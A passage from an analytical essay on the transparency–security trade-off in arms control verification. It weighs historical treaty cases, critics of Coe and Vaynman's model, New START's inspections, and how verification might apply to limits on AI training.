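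Testing can show that a filter leaks, but it can't prove that the filter is safe, because someone may later find a better attack. Daley points to recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but these are still far from a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. A filter also doesn't limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

### How much doubt to accept

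Governments have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate, however good the technology is. Daley uses Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification to show how hard this can be. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The danger was real, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave, and each side emphasised the assumptions that suited it.

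The transparency requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model offers a standard, but applying it means estimating how much a rival would gain from a secret training run, and experts disagree widely about that. Baker and colleagues also note that confirming a limit on training does not show that the limit makes anyone safer. Developers can improve some models without a new training run by giving them more computing time to answer each question.

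Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, and stricter inspection increases the fear of spying. Better AI can speed up this cycle by making records more revealing and by changing how much computation a dangerous model needs.

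This feedback loop is plausible but not inevitable. American officials escaped it in 1987 by reducing their own demands, but they could tolerate missing a few hidden missiles. A government that expected one secret training run to be decisive would find it much harder to do the same.

To slow the loop, Daley wants experts to test possible ways of cheating under assumptions both sides have agreed on in advance. The experts would disclose who funded the tests, and independent teams would repeat the tests. Either side would then need evidence that the existing checks were inadequate to demand more access. Some of the results would have to stay secret because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges, evaders can also use research on verification as a guide. Daley suggests giving these results to a panel that both governments trust, although rivals may struggle to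 agree on its members.

Technical work on verification can start before the politics is settled, as it did for nuclear testing. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI chips and training methods change too quickly for such a long process, so Daley proposes much shorter rounds of testing. These could begin unofficially or separately in each country, before either government has committed to a negotiating position.

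## How much of the rarity the trade-off explains

The evidence for the transparency–security trade-off still comes from weapons that predate AI. The predictions in the table follow from what officials thought a rival could see and what they thought inspectors would expose.

| Case | Visible without consent | What inspection would expose | Prediction | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
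| Large warships, 1922–36 | Ships under construction for years | Little, as nobody needed inspectors | Closed deal | Closed deal, with written declarations | Governments wanted to save money |
| Armies and aircraft, 1932–34 | Serving forces, but not reserves | Britain's shortages | No deal | No deal | Germany wanted to rearm |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Some deployed missiles, but not production | Targets and warhead secrets | No deal | No deal | A freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind |
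| SALT I, 1972 | Silos and submarines | Little, as nobody needed inspectors | Closed deal | Closed deal | The two arsenals had become roughly equal |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Too little, because launchers moved | Missile designs and factories | No deal | No deal | The two sides disagreed about which missiles to count |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Too little, because launchers moved | Much less, after both sides narrowed the inspections | Open deal | Open deal | Gorbachev changed Soviet policy |
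| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–89 | Orbits and tests, but not a satellite's purpose | Spy satellites and the Space Shuttle | No deal | No deal | Each side wanted to keep weapons the other lacked |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Factories, but not what they made | Trade secrets, limited by managed access | Open deal | Open deal | East–West hostility had eased |
| Germ-weapons inspections, 2001 | Very little | Biodefence and drug research | No deal | No deal | Inspectors might not have caught cheats |
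| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Very little | How Saddam's guards protected him | No deal | No lasting deal, then war | Washington wanted Saddam gone |
| Iran, 2015 | Large plants, but not the work inside | Little at nuclear plants, more at military bases | Open deal covering the plants | Open deal, until the United States left in 2018 | Iran needed relief from sanctions |
| AI training | Large data centres, but not their work | Training methods and military uses | No deal without better devices | No deal so far | A government may expect a decisive lead |

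The prediction matches the outcome in all eleven historical cases, but so does at least one other explanation.

The successful agreements have more in common than the failures do, and these similarities are the best evidence for the trade-off. Under the Washington treaty and SALT I, governments limited things a rival could count from outside. In the three successes that needed inspectors, negotiators put some places off limits to them: the inside of a missile factory, parts of a chemical plant, or Iran's military bases. Only defeated states, Germany and Iraq, had to accept inspectors almost anywhere. The rival explanations can account for why governments wanted an agreement, but they account less well for its form. Rough parity may explain why Moscow signed SALT I, for example, but not why the treaty limited silos instead of warheads.

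The failures have less in common, because the parties feared different things. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would find targets, Britain that France would discover its weakness, and Saddam that his enemies would learn how to reach him. American biotechnology companies feared that visitors would copy their discoveries. Coe and Vaynman's model describes the Soviet fear well and the biotechnology companies' fear poorly. Treating all these fears as one trade-off makes the theory broader but less precise.

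Each failed negotiation also faced a second obstacle, so it is hard to say how much of the rarity the trade-off explains. Suppose 100 negotiations failed, and dangerous inspection was an obstacle in 70 and a political dispute in 80. If every negotiation had at least one of these obstacles, 50 had both. Safe inspection would then have rescued only 20 of the 70 negotiations in which the trade-off was present.

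### Reading severity from what officials said

Coe and Vaynman rely solely on what policymakers said to judge how severe the trade-off was. A government may cite secrecy as a pretext, and a historian who already knows that talks failed may give too much weight to the officials who worried about inspectors.

Nancy Gallagher writes in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that opponents of arms control use technical claims that nobody can disprove to justify objections that are really political or parochial. The warning that inspectors might learn something dangerous can be such a claim, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

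However, much of the evidence was never meant for the public. The Admiralty wrote its memorandum for ministers, and Saddam was talking to his own officials. Maynard Glitman is an even better witness because he wanted a treaty and had no reason to invent an obstacle to one. But officials also argue for their own interests in private, as Soviet political leaders thought their generals were doing in 1986.

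States can also keep secrets for reasons other than defence. According to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021), early Cold War Soviet leaders worried that openness would make their own citizens doubt the authority of the Soviet system. That would be a sincere reason to refuse inspectors, but it would not show that inspections could have given the United States a military advantage.

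A government's response to an offer of less revealing inspections is better evidence of whether secrecy is the obstacle than what it says. If it accepts, secrecy was probably a real obstacle, but if it still refuses, something else probably matters more. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk came close to testing this, although Soviet leaders had already accepted inspectors in principle. Such tests are rare, partly because engineers may need years to build a device both sides trust.

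### What the 40 per cent figure measures

Using a historical dataset of national military capabilities and adjusting for inflation, Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Because a severe trade-off sometimes arose in each setting, they infer that it could be responsible for "a substantial portion of all failures to control arms".

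The 40 per cent figure shows that the theory applies to some very expensive rivalries, but not that the trade-off caused 40 per cent of military spending or of arms control failures. The total includes money for weapons that nobody proposed to limit, and the rivals would have kept large forces under any likely treaty.

Spending is also a poor way to count failures. If one negotiation between superpowers and 49 between poor neighbours all failed, the superpowers might account for nearly all the spending, but explaining their failure would leave the other 49 unexplained.

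Coe and Vaynman chose their settings to cover widely different periods, weapons and states. That is a sensible way to test whether the trade-off can operate under different conditions, but it cannot show how often it does. Their method also needs records of officials discussing inspection, so it favours negotiations that got far enough for inspection to matter.

Many adversaries never begin arms control talks. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that the question of why adversaries negotiate at all comes before that of how to enforce an agreement. China, for instance, has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is smaller, according to Reuters. Coe and Vaynman could reply that governments avoid talks they expect to fail over inspection. Some probably do, but when talks never begin, there is little evidence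 of why.

To estimate what share of the failures the trade-off explains, researchers would need a list of rivalries that includes those with no negotiations, and they would have to rate the danger of inspection without knowing the outcome of each case. Vaynman and Volpe's study of 24 technologies comes closest, since it includes technologies that no agreement has limited, but they used the history of the negotiations to decide some of their ratings.

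### Whether domestic politics comes first

Gallagher thinks the amount of verification a government wants depends on its political beliefs, such as its views on what its rival intends and what nuclear weapons are for. More data will not necessarily settle disagreements about these questions.

The history of American demands supports her. In the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States wanted proof that intrusive inspections worked before it would accept any limits. Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues then argued that a country's own intelligence was adequate if it could reveal militarily significant violations in time to respond. Their thinking influenced the agreements of the 1970s. The Reagan administration believed that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight a nuclear war and asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Mobile missiles explain part of that change, but American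 beliefs about the Soviet Union had also changed.

Gallagher doesn't deny that inspection can be dangerous. She describes a State Department panel, chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in the early 1950s, that recommended verification good enough to detect major violations but no more intrusive than the Soviet Union could tolerate. These are essentially Coe and Vaynman's two requirements. The panel did not expect a technical solution to be enough, so it also wanted the government to explain to Americans why nuclear superiority would not keep them safe for long.

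Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because the trade-off is usually severe. Hawks in one country demand more inspection than the other country can safely accept. If inspection exposed no secrets, the other country could accept it and the hawks would be satisfied.

The word "only" is too strong. According to Gallagher, some opponents of arms control demand terms because they expect the other side to refuse them, and would look for another objection if it accepted.

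When the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, for example, governments had already agreed on its inspections. Some senators doubted that monitoring would catch small tests, but others worried that American warheads would become unreliable without testing. Safer inspections could not have addressed that second concern. Domestic politics prevented a binding commitment, but the United States has complied with the treaty's terms anyway, as Dodge (2026) complains in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*.

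### Rivals who want an advantage

States also use arms control to compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, which is supposed to weaken the groups that promote war; stability, which means limiting weapons that reward whoever strikes first; and advantage over a dangerous rival. One treaty can serve all three. In the Washington Naval Treaty, for example, Britain and the United States limited Japan to six tons of capital ships for every ten that each of them was allowed.

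Coe and Vaynman answer that a state seeking superiority should still want it at the lowest possible cost. The Washington treaty supports their argument, since it preserved British and American superiority and saved everyone money.

But this works only if the rivals roughly agree on who would win an arms race. Suppose two states are dividing a stake worth 100, and each expects to win 65 of it after spending 10 on weapons. Each would need at least 55 from a treaty, or 110 in total. No treaty could satisfy both, even if inspectors learned nothing except whether the states were complying. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this possibility because both states in it know what each would get from a conflict.

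Other critics doubt that hostile states have any common interest in restraint. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when states need it least. Dodge's history of a century of agreements makes a similar case. Keith Payne writes in its foreword that political hostility has to ease before arms control can make progress.

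Even states with exactly opposite aims, like those in Coe and Vaynman's model, can gain from an agreement that saves them money on weapons. Trachtenberg's conclusion would follow if governments cared only about being ahead. In the earlier example, two equal states each gain 10 by agreeing not to arm. Neither is ahead with or without the agreement, so a government that cared only about its lead would not value the extra 10. Most governments do care about money, as the Washington treaty's signatories did.

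Trachtenberg and Dodge both note that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces after the 1972 agreements, and take this as evidence that Moscow never shared the American aim of stability. But the trade-off could also explain the expansion, because SALT I left both countries free to add warheads, which satellites could not see. The Soviet build-up is therefore weak evidence for either view.

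Trachtenberg also wrote in June 2025 that Moscow had no interest in "mutual restraint". Three months later, Putin proposed mutual restraint, offering to keep observing New START's limits for a year if the United States did the same, though the offer may have been tactical.

Gray's observation about timing is harder to answer. Egel and Vaynman cite the INF Treaty as an agreement negotiated amid tense relations, but relations were much better in 1987 than in 1983, when the first talks collapsed. Better relations also weaken the trade-off, because a state that does not expect an attack loses less by showing a rival its missiles. The improvement may therefore have produced the treaty directly or by making inspectors tolerable, and we cannot tell which from the INF negotiations.

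Past cheating is a weaker argument against new agreements. Egel and Vaynman point out that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also survived the violation. This case is a problem for Trachtenberg's argument and for Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that a state ends a deal when it catches its rival cheating.

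Cameron (2020) suggests in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. This motive may explain why two enemies wanted agreements, but it does not explain why they accepted inspectors in 1987 and not in 1964.

### When openness could harm both sides

Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, questions the assumption that greater openness about nuclear weapons always makes states safer. He warns that it could weaken deterrence by setting off an arms build-up or making nuclear use more likely. If inspectors discovered that one country's missiles were easy to destroy, that country might build more of them or plan to launch them early in a crisis.

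This supports Coe and Vaynman's view that transparency has a drawback, but it differs from the one in their model, where what harms the inspected state helps the inspecting state. A country that launches early because it feels exposed endangers both. The inspecting state might therefore prefer to know less, even if it did not intend to exploit what it learned. The model does not include this reason for limiting inspections.

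### New START as a counter-test

New START is a test of whether a deal will last once both sides have found inspection tolerable. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The other eight were at sites for non-deployed weapons.

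In 1964, American officials warned that inspecting re-entry vehicles could reveal warhead secrets, but under New START the United States and Russia let inspectors count them. The quotas allowed each side 162 inspections in the nine full years before the COVID-19 pandemic, and they were routine until 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years with inspections still on hold. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, as reported in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. Russia said it was retaliating for an American ban on flights from Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, according to The Washington Times (2023). It also claimed that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out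 of the United States. These complaints were about unequal treatment rather than what American inspectors might learn.

Putin gave a reason closer to the trade-off when he suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He accused NATO of helping Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases with drones, the Press Herald reported. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Russia suspends nuclear arms pact* quoted him as calling it "sheer nonsense" to let NATO countries inspect Russian defence sites during such a confrontation.

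Russia barred the inspectors four months before drones first struck its bomber bases in December 2022, so fear of helping Ukraine's attacks does not explain why it first refused inspections. That fear may explain why Russia kept inspectors out afterwards, because an inspector at a bomber base might have seen what the drones had damaged and how Russia was defending the rest.

The inspection procedures had not changed since 2011, but the war had made the same information more dangerous. In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, the value of fighting an open state stays the same from one period to the next, so a deal that works once works indefinitely. In practice, the trade-off has to remain tolerable for as long as the deal lasts.

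In June 2023 the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing data from its missile tests, according to The Washington Times (2023). Deep Cuts' *New START's Uncertain Future* warned that, without inspections and notifications, each side would gradually lose confidence that the other was keeping to the limit on deployed warheads.

Yet the limits apparently outlasted the inspections by almost six years. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament in February 2026 that Russia was still observing the limits and expected the United States to do the same for now. His statement does not prove that Russia complied. If Russia did comply, unilateral monitoring may have been enough to deter cheating for a few years, or neither country may have wanted many more deployed weapons.

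Inspection was not the main reason New START ended without a replacement. The United States never formally answered Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits for another year. Under that offer, each country would have relied mostly on its own intelligence to check compliance, and Russia would not have had to admit inspectors to its bases.

American officials wanted a treaty that covered more weapons and more countries. Liang reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, called Russia's larger stock of tactical nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. He also wanted to address the growth of China's arsenal. Inspection could become a serious obstacle to such a treaty because tactical warheads are small and easy to hide, but the governments have not begun to negotiate one.

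A tolerable trade-off between transparency and security was enough for the United States and Russia to make New START and extend it, but not to replace it. The model includes only two states, so it cannot account for an American government that, because China is building more weapons, no longer wants a treaty that limits Russia but not China.

### Political upheaval and the timing of agreements

New START also shows that much can change while the weapons and the means of inspecting them stay the same. Vaynman studies one such change, domestic political volatility, which includes new leaders, cabinet changes and public unrest. Using case studies and her catalogue of agreements, she concludes that volatility makes arms control more likely on average.

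Suppose a new leader takes power in a rival state, and a government's estimate of the chance that the rival has a strong incentive to cheat falls from 90 per cent to 60. The government still thinks a strong incentive is more likely than not, but it may now risk a closely monitored agreement. If the change of leader instead raised the estimate from 10 per cent to 40, the government would want a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge. The government does not need to know in either case whether the new leader is better or worse than the last.

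Vaynman's theory is a second explanation of why some agreements provide for inspectors and others require only written reports. It is compatible with the trade-off, because an upheaval can make a government willing to try inspection without making inspection any safer.

An average effect cannot show that upheaval is sufficient for arms control. Governments change somewhere almost every year, while states have reached only about two agreements every three years, so most changes of government produce no arms control. Upheaval may also bring leaders to power who want different policies, as Gorbachev did. A statistical link between upheaval and agreements could therefore reflect those policies as well as a rival's uncertainty about them.

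### Scoring how strict verification is

To compare agreements more systematically, researchers need a measure of how much monitoring each one contains. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, describes one built at a two-day event in April 2026. The participants used data from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, on 31 agreements.

Their score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six things:

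- how many verification mechanisms an agreement has
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- what the agreement provides for the parties' own satellites and other intelligence
- how many stages of a weapon's life the monitoring covers

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access count most. Users can change the weights, which changes the ranking.

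| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.8 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | The United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 | The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | In force |
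| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | In force |

Wan and colleagues found that states verify more dangerous weapons more strictly, by 14 points on average, but the exceptions are large. The Biological Weapons Convention covers weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, yet it scores far below Open Skies, which lets members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. They attribute the high scores of the American–Soviet treaties to both sides having the same incentive and ability to demand strict verification.

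Three of the four highest scores belong to treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had more military secrets to protect than almost any other government. They also had the most reason to check each other, which could explain the high scores without contradicting the trade-off. Friendly states have less need for inspectors, so they may sign agreements with low scores even when inspection would be safe.

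The four agreements in the table with the strictest inspection have all ended or lost a main party, while the three with the weakest remain in force. That doesn't mean strict inspection destroys treaties, because states find it easier to keep a promise not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, where few ever wanted them, than to limit the missiles they rely on.

The scores alone cannot test the trade-off. They measure how much inspectors may do, but not what else inspectors would learn. The data also cover only agreements that states reached, whereas the trade-off should matter most in negotiations that failed. A test would need a second score for this collateral information and data on failed negotiations.

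### The prediction about open societies

Coe and Vaynman expect two open societies to reach arms control agreements more often than pairs in which one or both are closed. Researchers could test this prediction across many countries, but they would have to compare only adversaries, because friendly states have less reason to limit each other's weapons.

Coe and Vaynman left this test to future work, and two later studies do not carry it out. Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies instead of pairs of states, and Wan and colleagues score only agreements that exist.

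The prediction would be hard to test because few open societies are rivals, and those that are may differ from other rivals in ways that also affect agreements. Their disputes may be milder, for example, which would make deals easier for reasons unrelated to inspection. Their legislatures may also reject treaties more often, as the US Senate rejected the test ban, which could hide an advantage of openness.

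Coe and Vaynman also suspect that satellites and electronic surveillance help explain why states made most of their agreements in the later twentieth century. But there were many more states by then. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, so a fair comparison would count agreements per pair of rivals rather than per decade. If better surveillance was the reason, the increase should be largest for weapons that satellites can see.
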